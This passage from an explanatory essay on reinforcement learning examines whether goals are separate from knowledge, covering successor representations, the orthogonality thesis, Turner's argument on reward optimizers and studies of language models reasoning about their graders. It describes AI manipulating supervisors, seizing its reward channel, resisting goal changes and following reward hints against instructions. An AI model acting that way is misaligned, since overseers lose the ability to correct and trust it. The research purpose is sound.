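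The reward function in this proposal contains knowledge about what the user wants and changes as the system learns more. Silver and Sutton note that one could also treat the user's feedback as the overall reward and the adjustable number as an internal reward that serves it. This resembles Singh and colleagues' search for the reward that led to the highest fitness.

Silver and Sutton expect such feedback to correct many mistakes gradually. If an agent made too many paperclips, people would show concern and the reward function would change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

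Byrnes had already described a difficulty with this kind of correction in 2021. An AI that is too eager to invent a better solar panel may choose its words to manipulate the people supervising it. Byrnes would use a separate signal, for clear and honest communication, to train the part that chooses words. Byrnes also warns of a period when an agent can undermine its supervisors' tools but does not yet accept correction. The same problem could arise with adjustable rewards, because feedback can correct an agent only if the agent does not control the feedback.

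The idea has attracted investment. *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post, reports that Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with initial funding of around a billion dollars.

### Prediction and reward in language models

Language models provide a different kind of test, because they learn in separate stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Engineers then often fine-tune it on worked examples and apply reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer to a mathematics or programming problem.

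In 2021, Silver and colleagues doubted that learning from existing data could be enough for intelligence, because prediction does not tell an agent which action to choose, and a record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes almost the opposite view, that pretraining limits what a model can do and later training cannot bring out an ability the model did not acquire in pretraining.

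Researchers often test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise its success rate on a single attempt to 60%. That is a large practical improvement, but the model could already find the answer.

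*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved each within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught a model to format its answers correctly. Another 2,000 steps also improved its reasoning, and accuracy rose from 30% to about 41% even when grading ignored format.

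The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that precedes it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model improved its results whether it had one attempt at a problem or 32. When the model was first fine-tuned on worked solutions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable at what it could already do.

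In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining and post-training in chess, where they could control all the data. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. The better a model predicted human games after pretraining, the better it did after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes made correct moves more likely that the model had almost never made before, but it also reinforced wrong moves. For the smallest model compared, the best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew.

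Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on what the model can already do. If it occasionally finds complete solutions, reward makes them more frequent. If it knows each step but rarely combines them, reward may teach it the combination. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could carry out every step but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution and so never earned a reward. This is a more precise version of Roitblat's point about selection. After a modest amount of training on combined steps, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

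These results count against the view that reward only brings out abilities gained in pretraining, since some models learned new combinations of them. They also show how much learning from reward depends on predictive pretraining in practice. AlphaZero became stronger than AlphaGo without first imitating human games, which supporters of learning from experience can cite. But Shen and colleagues say that skipping imitation is not yet practical for language models, because an untrained model has so many possible outputs that it would hardly ever earn a reward. Most of the evidence comes from small models, so it does not establish how much each stage of training contributes in the largest ones.

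Silver and colleagues could accept all of this, because they made no promises about efficiency and allowed agents to use prediction as a means to reward. However, a language model learns to predict text before it receives any reward for solving problems, and engineers can later train copies of the same model on different rewards. Much of the model's knowledge therefore did not arise to serve the reward it ends up with, contrary to what their account of knowledge suggests.

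## How goals came to look independent of knowledge

Engineers who train copies of one language model on different rewards are adding goals to knowledge that already exists. The notation of reinforcement learning makes this seem natural because it uses one symbol for how the world behaves and another for what counts as success. The notation describes tasks, not agents, but it is easy to infer from it that an agent divides in the same way, so that nothing it learns about the world could change what it is trying to do.

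### Pairing any reward with any environment

A Markov decision process specifies the transition probabilities p(s' | s, a) and the expected rewards r(s, a) separately, over the same states and actions. The can-collecting robot has five state-action pairs. Its designer can assign any five rewards to them or fit a better battery, and neither change requires the other. Every combination of rewards and transition probabilities is a well-defined task with at least one best policy.

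Bowling and colleagues go further by defining goals without reference to an environment. The environment only limits which histories can happen. The kitchen owner can prefer apples to bananas before anyone has built the kitchen. Bowling and colleagues put goals first so that the agent still has to compute how to represent its surroundings and what to do in them.

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, shows the separation in numbers. The value of a state depends on which states the agent will go on to visit and on how rewarding they are, and a successor representation keeps these two factors apart. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, and let r be the list of rewards for being in each state. As *Reward Bases* explains, the values of all the states are then

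V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + ... = (I + γP + γ²P² + ...)r = (I − γP)⁻¹r

The term γPr is the expected reward one step ahead, discounted once, and the later terms continue the pattern. I is the identity matrix, which leaves r as it is. The last step uses the same rule that turns 1 + γ + γ² + ... into 1/(1 − γ). Each entry of (I − γP)⁻¹ is the number of steps the agent can expect to spend in one state after starting from another, with later steps discounted. (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, start counting at the next state, so their matrix has an extra factor of P.)

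Take an agent that alternates between two states, with γ = 0.5. If it starts in state 1, it is there now, two steps later, four steps later and so on, which adds up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 4/3. Its time in state 2 adds up to 1/2 + 1/8 + ... = 2/3. The whole matrix and the values for two different rewards are:

| Starting state | Discounted steps in state 1 | Discounted steps in state 2 | Value with reward (1, 0) | Value with reward (0, 1) |
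|---|---|---|---|---|
| state 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| state 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Moving the reward from state 1 to state 2 swaps the values, but the matrix does not change.

The same calculation breaks down the robot's value of 12.41 for a low battery. Under its best policy, a robot that starts with a low battery spends an expected 6.207 discounted steps with a high battery. It collects two cans on average in each of these steps and none while recharging, so the value is 6.207 × 2.

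An agent can learn the matrix without receiving any rewards, because the update doesn't depend on what the states are worth. After each step, the agent moves the row for the state it left towards one count for that state plus γ times the row for the state it reached.

In environments with too many states to count, an agent can predict features of states instead. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that this decouples dynamics from rewards, so that an agent has to relearn only whichever of the two changed. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that knows how to open a fridge and how to open a drawer. For each policy, it stores a prediction of how much apple, milk, fork and knife it will encounter. If someone asks for milk, the agent gives milk a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, and opening the fridge scores higher without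 any new learning.

### Three kinds of independence

The statement that goals are independent of knowledge can mean three things:

1. Separate specification: someone can write down a goal and a description of the world without either restricting the other.
2. Stable goals: what an agent learns does not change its goal.
3. Separate storage: an agent keeps its goal in one part of itself and its knowledge in another.

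The mathematics shows that a goal can be specified separately from knowledge, at least if a reward can express it. It doesn't settle whether the goal stays the same as the agent learns or whether the agent stores it separately from its knowledge, and an agent can have either property without the other. In Silver and Sutton's proposal for adjustable rewards, a separate network holds the reward function, but that function changes as the system learns what its user wants. The model-free robot's goal is stable, since a can earns 1 however much the robot learns, but its five stored numbers mix how much a can is worth with how the battery behaves.

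The robot's goal is stable only if "goal" refers to that rule, which is outside the agent. The textbook defines the reward computation as something the agent cannot change arbitrarily, so stability in this sense follows almost directly from the definition and is not evidence about what is inside the agent.

Showing that something inside the agent is stable requires three extra premises. The first is that training gave the agent a goal that matches the reward function, which is uncertain for trained neural networks. The second is that the concepts the agent uses to represent that goal keep their meaning as it learns. The third is that nobody, including the agent, has both the means and a reason to change the goal.

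Separate storage needs a different premise, that the agent has the same structure as the description of its task. Carvalho and colleagues' comparison of three kinds of agent shows how much this varies:

| Agent | What it stores | If the rewards change | If the environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| model-based | transitions and rewards | corrects the entry and plans again | corrects the entry and plans again |
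| successor representation | expected visits and rewards | recomputes values at once, for its old policy | relearns much of the matrix |
| model-free | values | relearns values | relearns values |

Storing goals and knowledge separately can also slow an agent down. Carvalho and colleagues point out that an agent with a full model can answer almost any question about the future if it has enough time to compute. With stored predictions, an agent can answer only certain questions, but it can do so quickly. An agent that has to act fast may therefore do better if it stores answers that already combine goal and knowledge.

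### Rewards that the agent has to discover

The textbook's dynamics function p(s', r | s, a) makes the reward a fact about the world, on the same footing as the next state. One can still pull the two apart to compute values, because

Σ p(s', r | s, a)[r + γv(s')] = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s' | s, a)v(s')

where the first sum is over s' and r and the second is over s'. Average rewards and transition probabilities are therefore enough to find the best policy. But the joint function contains more information than they do. When the robot searches on a low battery, a reward of −3 always comes with a high battery, and a reward for cans always comes with a low one. If its battery gauge failed, it could work out its charge from the reward.

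A new robot has to learn from experience that collecting cans brings reward, just as it learns how fast its battery drains. Suppose that after some months the robot stops picking up steel cans. The office may have stopped rewarding them, in which case the goal changed and the robot found out. Or steel cans may never have brought reward and the robot had wrongly assumed that all cans were alike, in which case the goal stayed the same and only the robot's knowledge improved. The robot's behaviour could be identical in both cases, and so could the correction to its stored numbers.

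On one reading, the robot's goal is always to get as much reward as possible, and everything about cans is knowledge of how to do so. Learning then cannot change the goal, but the robot has the same goal as a chess program, and a designer who replaces its reward function changes a fact about its world rather than its goal. Separate specification relies on the opposite reading, in which the reward function expresses the goal, so any inference from it to stable goals must keep to that reading throughout.

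### Where the states come from

A reward function assigns numbers to states or transitions, so reinforcement learning first defines states without mentioning rewards, then defines rewards in terms of states. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that this order tacitly assumes an agent can describe a situation before anything matters to it. They think the goal shapes the description. For example, a person crossing a busy road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while a person hailing a taxi needs to represent which approaching cars are free.

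Amir and colleagues' main example is a walk to a park. If you only want to get there, six routes are equivalent and you can treat them as one. If you also want coffee on the way, you have to distinguish the routes that pass your favourite café from those that don't. They take this idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under one concept when they serve the same purpose. To a thirsty person, various objects count as cups because you can drink from any of them.

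Amir and colleagues make this precise by defining a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Two distributions belong to the same "telic state" (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose) if the goal ranks them equally. The goal therefore comes first, and the states are derived from it.

This is a weaker challenge to separate specification than it appears. Amir and colleagues, like Bowling and colleagues, start from preferences over distributions of experience, which are defined without reference to the environment. They also assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, and they set aside how it acquired one. Wanting coffee makes it useful to know which routes pass the café, but doesn't change where the café is. The example does show that an agent's goal can determine which facts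 it represents.

They also suggest that an agent's abilities should influence its goals. If an agent cannot reach some telic state through small enough changes to its policy, their algorithm inserts an intermediate state and revises the goal accordingly. Early in a game of chess, checkmate is too far away to guide a player's moves, so they recommend a more local goal, such as developing the pieces. This resembles the practice of fitting rewards to an agent's limits. However, a player so intent on developing pieces that they ignored a checkmate would have misunderstood the game. It seems better to say that the player adopts a subgoal while the final goal is still to win.

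A description of the state that closely fits one goal may be useless for another. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the example of a grid in which moving right is always best. An agent that only needs to choose the best action can treat all the squares as a single state. An agent that predicts future reward has to distinguish the columns, though it can merge the squares within each one. If the task changes so that moving left is best in one column, only the second agent can find the new policy, because the first can't tell which column it is in.

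Abel and Ho give the example of someone planning a drive through a familiar town, who will probably leave the bike paths out of their mental map because cars cannot use them. The simpler map ranks the possible drives in the same order as a complete one would. If the driver decides to cycle instead, the map lacks the paths they need. Abel and Ho connect this to work by Grimm and colleagues on artificial agents, whose world models can be inaccurate and still allow effective planning, as long as they lead to the right values. What an agent with limited memory knows can therefore depend on its goals.

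The choice of states also affects what counts as a change of goal. Psychologists test whether an animal's behaviour is goal-directed or habitual by making an outcome less rewarding, and Abel and Ho give the example of moving the water in a maze. If each state is a location, moving the water changes the reward function. The reward drops from 1 to 0 at the old corner and rises from 0 to 1 at the new one, while the rat can still move through the maze as before. If the state also records whether the rat is drinking, the transitions change instead, because going to the old corner no longer leads to a drink, and the reward for drinking stays the same. A rat with a successor representation would have to revise only its rewards if it represented locations, but would have to relearn its predictions if it represented drinking. The injections that made Adams and Dickinson's rats refuse sugar pellets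 are a cleaner test, since they changed how rewarding the pellet itself was.

### Predictions that depend on an earlier goal

The matrix for the two-state agent stayed the same when the reward moved, but only because the agent kept alternating. Suppose it can choose at every step whether to stay or move. Alternating is then the best policy for neither reward, and the matrix is different for each policy:

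| Policy | Row for state 1 | Row for state 2 | Values with reward (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to state 1 and stay | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| alternate | 4/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 4/3 | 2/3, 4/3 |
| go to state 2 and stay | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |

An agent that learned while state 1 was rewarded has the matrix in the top row. When the reward moves to state 2, this matrix gives values of 0 and 1. These values are correct for an agent that keeps heading for state 1, but the best policy has values of 1 and 2. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes more generally that a new reward usually requires a new optimal policy, which the successor representation alone does not straightforwardly provide.

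Carvalho and colleagues show how much the matrix for a single maze can change with the agent's policy. For an agent that wanders at random, the entry for one square on the way to the goal is 0.16. For an agent that takes the shortest path, the entry for the same square is 0.66, and the entries for squares off the path are 0.

An agent can reduce this dependence in several ways. Carvalho and colleagues describe the recomputed values as a good first guess that the agent can then improve. The agent can also store predictions for several policies and, in each state, choose the action that looks best under any of them. If the new reward is a weighted combination of rewards it has trained on, this method does at least as well as every stored policy. But it may still miss the best policy, and the agent cannot use it to pursue anything its features leave out. For example, the agent with the fridge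 and the drawer can look for milk, but not specifically for fresh milk, because it has no feature for freshness.

People seem to have similar trouble. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments by Momennejad and colleagues in which people struggled to adapt when the transitions changed or when they needed a new policy. This would be expected if people store predictions that assume their usual behavior.

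Even a purely factual world model will be most accurate where the agent's past goals took it. A defender of separate storage can argue that a full world model avoids the problem, because the probability of each next state given a state and an action is the same whatever the agent's policy. But the agent's estimates of those probabilities depend on where it has been. A robot that always recharges when its battery is low never finds out how often searching instead would run the battery flat.

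The separation also looks doubtful in brains. Amir and colleagues review evidence that place cells, which were thought to form a fixed map of an animal's surroundings, preferentially represent goal locations, and that grid cells, which were thought to supply the map's coordinates, adapt to the animal's current goals. Other studies found information about value mixed with map-like information in prefrontal regions. Amir and colleagues predict that areas researchers associate with either states or values will encode both together, though they call their predictions speculative. This evidence makes separate storage less likely but doesn't rule it out, because signals in the same region could still come from separate systems.

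### Models of environments and models of agents

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan suggest that researchers rarely spell out their premises about agents because the field has no standard mathematical model of an agent. It does have a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process. They regard Q-learning, a popular algorithm that updates stored action values, as only one example of how an agent could work. They add that, without a general model, the field struggles even to define the difference between model-based and model-free agents. Stable goals and separate storage are claims about agents, so the standard theory is unlikely to contain a proof of either.

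Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also criticize treating learning as the search for a solution. On this view, a task comes with a fixed reward, the agent looks for the best policy, and it can stop learning once it has found one. The goal cannot change during learning because it defines what the agent is looking for. They would rather treat learning as continual adaptation, in which an agent never stops improving. An agent could still keep the same goal throughout, but the theory would no longer guarantee it.

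The criticism is largely fair, although theorems about agents do exist. One shows that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a world model, but it applies to agents that take a goal as input, so it assumes that the goal is specified separately.

Two years later, Abel and Ho argued for treating goals as distinct from knowledge. They describe goals as representations that control rational behaviour and combine with other representations. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured may learn that regular stretching prevents injuries and add it to their training without changing their goal. Abel and Ho suggest that this ability to combine with new knowledge may be the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

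An agent with several goals needs to combine them before it works out what to do. Suppose a rat can reach a big cheese by a detour past a small blue cheese on one side or a small pink cheese on the other. If the rat wants all three, averaging the two routes sends it straight to the big cheese and past neither of the small ones. It has to combine its goals first and then plan a route, which it could not do if it had stored only the two routes.

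This is a good argument that separate goals are useful, but it does not show that every successful agent has them. Whether every successful agent does depends partly on how goals are defined. Abel and Ho contrast goals with habits, so an agent whose knowledge and motivation are thoroughly mixed might count as having sophisticated habits instead of goals. They also say they do not intend their two properties as necessary and sufficient conditions.

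A distinct goal also doesn't have to take the form of a reward. Abel and Ho compare the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more, which rank a person's options in much the same way. Cooking at home is easier to plan for, because a person can start with a single dish instead of listing all the restaurants to avoid. How well an agent can combine a goal with its knowledge therefore depends on how it represents the goal, as well as on what it prefers.

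### Utility and probability before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning did not invent the division between goals and knowledge. Decision theory already calculated the expected utility of an act from two separate ingredients:

expected utility of an act = Σ probability of each state × utility of the act's outcome in that state

Suppose a walk without an umbrella has a utility of 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain, and a walk with one has a utility of 8 in any weather. If the chance of rain is 10%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 9 and is the better choice. If the forecast changes to 60%, that expected utility falls to 4, and taking the umbrella is better. The new forecast changes the decision but not the utility of any outcome.

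Amir and colleagues trace this division back to David Hume, who warned against deriving what ought to be from what is. In their account, the split between facts and values shaped theories of rational choice, which expressed preferences as utilities. Leonard Savage and others then added an explicit description of the states of the world that a decision depends on. Reinforcement learning later introduced reward signals, so that agents could learn their preferences between states by trial and error. This history of similar ideas does not establish that the founders of reinforcement learning had Hume in mind, but it does rule out their notation as the origin of the division.

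Amir and colleagues name the theory of dynamical systems as another source. Physicists describe a pendulum by its angle and angular velocity because these are enough to predict how it will swing. Even this apparently neutral description serves the purpose of prediction and control. An antique dealer would want to know different things about the same pendulum.

Decision theory can also describe a choice without explaining it. Suppose a person values one ticket that pays a dollar if it rains as much as two tickets that each pay a dollar if it stays dry. They may think rain is twice as likely as dry weather, or they may think both are equally likely but find a dollar twice as useful in the rain, when they need a taxi. Both explanations fit because the choice depends only on the product of probability and utility. A theorist can decide between them by assuming that a dollar is equally useful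 in any weather, but the person's choice does not show that they store beliefs and desires separately.

Reinforcement learning mainly changed where the goal is located. In decision theory the utilities belong to the person who decides, whereas in the textbook's diagram the reward arrives from the environment along its own arrow, and an engineer usually wrote the rule that produces it. This makes it much easier to think of a goal as an input that someone else can replace. Even this had a precedent in control engineering, where the engineer chose the measure that a controller was to optimize.

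### The orthogonality thesis

Writers on the risks of advanced AI have made the strongest use of the idea that goals are independent of intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) formulated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. An agent can use that skill to pursue any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach.

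Bostrom argues for the orthogonality thesis without using a model from reinforcement learning. He compares the thesis with Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, but his argument does not depend on that view. Even if some beliefs could motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to outweigh those beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. Bostrom also allows exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complex goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

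A later defence of the thesis, Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, does use reinforcement learning. Armstrong argues that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, which the agent gets for bringing about the states the goal calls for. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would then pursue the goal as well as any agent could, whatever the reward signal. Armstrong also describes an agent whose program contains an explicit utility function. The thesis is trivially true for such an agent, because a programmer could substitute any other function.

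Armstrong concedes that this step from separate specification to a claim about agents is limited, because neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings do not have a clear and separate utility function. He offers other arguments for such agents. One is that human goals vary enormously, so an AI modelled on a human mind could have any goal that some person has had. Another is that a human society, which is itself a kind of intelligent agent, could pursue almost any goal if it had enough resources and a strong motive. Neither argument depends on rewards. The two texts therefore show that reinforcement learning gave Armstrong some of his evidence, but not that it gave rise to the thesis, which he took from Bostrom.

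The argument from AIXI is weaker than it looks because AIXI tends to take control of its reward channel. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that AIXI therefore cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks. AIXI may still be an example of great intelligence combined with a strange goal, but that goal is the same whatever task the designer had in mind.

A designer could give AIXI a utility function over states of the world instead of a reward signal. But AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about what the world is like, so the function has to apply to whichever one turns out to be right. A commenter in *Save the princess*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that one proposal deals with this by assuming that the utility function already covers every computable way of describing the world. For a goal such as making diamonds, the designer would have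 to specify in advance what counts as a diamond under theories of physics nobody has thought of. Writing the function as a symbol does not make it any easier to specify.

The orthogonality thesis also does not imply stable goals. Armstrong says he is trying to show only that intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, not that goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. Bostrom argues for stability separately, under the name goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. His argument requires an agent that represents its final goals and judges its own future by them, which is far more than the mathematics of rewards provides.

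Bostrom lists several situations in which such an agent might change its goals anyway. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it. It might drop a part of its utility function if storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the point about trust, arguing that an advanced AI might change its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making threats and resisting blackmail, provided that other agents can at least partly observe the function. They see a conflict with the orthogonality thesis because the agent's intelligence would influence which changes it made. Their argument does conflict with the expectation that an agent's goals will stay fixed as it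 becomes more capable, but not with Armstrong's version of the thesis, which concerns the goals an intelligent agent could have rather than the ones it would keep.

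## Whether an agent trained on reward comes to pursue reward

Bostrom's argument for stable goals assumes an agent that already represents its final goals. Whether training on reward produces such an agent, and whether reward is among the goals it represents, depends on what reward does inside a learning algorithm.

### Reward as a multiplier

Many learning algorithms, including those that engineers use to train language models, adjust a policy directly. The policy's behaviour depends on a set of numbers called parameters, written θ. After each action, the simplest policy-gradient method makes the following change:

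change in θ = α × reward × ∇ log π(a | s)

The step size α is a small constant, and the last factor, the gradient, is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. A positive reward moves the parameters in that direction, a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged.

If an action has later consequences, the return from that action onwards replaces the reward as the multiplier. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task. Without discounting, every action in the task then has the same multiplier.

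Suppose the can-collecting robot has a low battery and can only search or wait. Its policy stores one preference h for each action, and a formula called softmax turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(search) = e^h(search) / (e^h(search) + e^h(wait))

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The robot searches. The gradient is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the search preference and −0.5 for the wait preference. With α = 0.5, and ignoring later rewards, the three possible results of the search have these effects:

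| Reward | New preferences (search, wait) | New probability of searching |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75, −0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.62 |
| −3 | −0.75, 0.75 | 0.18 |

Half of all searches make searching more likely, although waiting is better on average (1 against −0.5). Over many trials, the average change in the search preference is

α × π(search) × π(wait) × (average reward for searching − average reward for waiting)

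which is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1.5), or about −0.19 for the first update. The algorithm therefore tends to increase the expected reward. But the policy takes only the state as its input, and the learning algorithm uses the reward outside it, which is why a trained robot can go on working without any reward. If the designer added 10 to every reward, the average change would be the same, so nobody could tell from the trained preferences whether waiting had earned 1 or 11.

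### Testing for a goal by removing its worth

Adams and Dickinson's experiment with rats and sugar pellets was a devaluation test, which shows whether an animal's behaviour depends on what it currently wants. Once the rats no longer wanted the pellets, they pressed the lever less from the start of the test.

The timing matters because even an agent with only stored values would stop eventually. Suppose its value for pressing the lever is 5. That could mean a guaranteed pellet worth 5 or an even chance of a pellet worth 10, because the value combines the chance of a pellet with its worth. If the pellet becomes worthless, the stored value is still 5 at the first press. If each unrewarding press then reduces the value by a tenth, it falls to 4.5, then 4.05, and drops below half its original level after seven presses. An agent that stores the chance of a pellet separately from its worth can lower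 the value to 0 before pressing at all.

Abel and Ho describe an immediate change in behavior after the nausea treatment as evidence that an animal represents a goal. The robot with two preferences would fail this test because nothing in its policy represents cans. But passing the test would not show that an animal pursues reward. A rat may be pursuing the pellets or the reward they produce in its brain, and the treatment spoils both. To find out which, an experimenter would have to offer one without the other.

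### Turner's argument

In 2022, AI safety researcher Alex Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, the agent would choose reward and no pizza over pizza and no reward. Because the definition concerns choices, an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

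Turner argued that deep reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimizers, because reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and those thoughts need not be about reward. If you go out for pizza with friends after work, for example, the first bite triggers a reward that strengthens thoughts like "the shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends." If you had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would become stronger, and enough such experiences could turn you into someone who cares about reward for its own sake.

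Turner applied this to an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever helped the AI to recognize and pick up trash. If the AI later works out what the button does, it could predict that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it, and that it would then put away less trash. An AI that cares about putting away trash therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Like Bostrom's argument, this one assumes an agent that already has a goal and can foresee how its goals might change.

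Certain algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return, but Turner pointed out that the proofs assume conditions real agents do not meet, such as trying every action. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of taking some action on each attempt has only about a 1% chance of taking it in 10,000 attempts. A large reward for an action has no effect on a policy that never tries it, just as people do not become addicted to a drug they have never taken, however rewarding it would be.

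Turner also claimed that designers should choose rewards for the tendencies they build in the agent, and that a reward function should not be understood as a statement of how good each outcome is. The novelty bonus for the worm-hunting agent fits this description, because it helped the agent eat worms even though the designer did not care about novelty. The claim conflicts less with the reward hypothesis than it may seem to, because the hypothesis concerns how rewards rank policies for the designer, while Turner's argument mainly concerns how the same numbers multiply updates in the algorithm.

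### Replies to Turner

Turner considered it a mistake to apply textbook statements about maximizing reward to trained agents. A defender of the textbooks can answer that these statements correctly describe the designer's objective and were never about the trained policy. But people easily confuse the objective with the policy, and Turner reports doing so himself even after earning a doctorate in the field.

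Another reply is that some agents are built to pursue reward. Turner accepted that AIXI is one, though he doubted that any real system resembles it. A model-based agent that predicts the reward of each plan and carries out the best one is closer to AIXI than a policy that merely stores preferences is. Turner's argument was mainly about model-free policy-gradient methods, and he suggested that the important factor is probably how much of an agent's computation is searching through plans while it runs.

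Exploration can also teach an agent to press a reward button. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing a button worth 100, and happens to try it. A single update with α = 0.5 makes it almost certain to press again. Turner answered that trainers should keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. His conclusion therefore depends partly on how careful the trainers are.

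The most serious reply is that training keeps whatever scores well, and an agent that cares about reward should score well on every task. Turner answered that evolution likewise selected for descendants, yet produced people who care about many other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the agent gets its reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training cannot distinguish an interest in reward from an interest in red objects. Langosco and others produced a similar mix-up in a 2022 experiment, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right of the level instead.

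Training on many tasks weakens this answer. Reward is common to all the tasks, while a red object may accompany it in only some. Turner acknowledged that every task might then strengthen thinking about reward, while only some would strengthen thinking about trash. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders judges that reinforcement learning favours models that seek reward within the current episode, and considers such models the most likely outcome.

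Redwood Research agrees that reward-seeking is plausible, but lists other motives that would do about as well in training. A model might want to be selected for deployment, seek high reward only as a means to a long-term goal, or have a mix of narrower motives that together produce high scores. One way to tell some of these apart is what Redwood calls an honest test, in which developers give a model real control of its reward in an isolated setting and tell it the truth about the situation. A model that cares only about current reward should take the maximum, while one that wants to be deployed should decline. The test works only if the model believes the developers.

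Turner later revised part of the argument. In 2022 he had asked why a model would have thoughts about reward that reinforcement could strengthen early in training. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood that pretraining on text could supply them. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether training then strengthens such thoughts.

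### Reasoning about graders during training

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from o3, a language model that OpenAI trained to reason in writing before it answers. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined copies of the model saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. When these copies were given alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the course of this training, although the training itself included no alignment tests.

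OpenAI also tracked a broader category it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming increased in tests of both alignment and capabilities. In at least one environment, it increased while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase there.

A model can reason about a grader without pursuing its approval. OpenAI observed very little successful cheating in the training environments over the same period and does not regard metagaming as harmful in itself. It warns that a model's written reasoning may not show whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

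*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test in which a hint about the reward conflicts with a direct instruction. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when told in the prompt that this was unwanted and that people would review its reasoning. Renaming the reward made little difference, so the model was not just reacting to one word.

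*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings by the AI company Anthropic that provide evidence from inside models. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, weakening an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so in this model, at least, that representation was helping to produce high scores.

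### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI designed an experiment that resembles a devaluation test. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they changed those beliefs and observed the effect on the model's behaviour.

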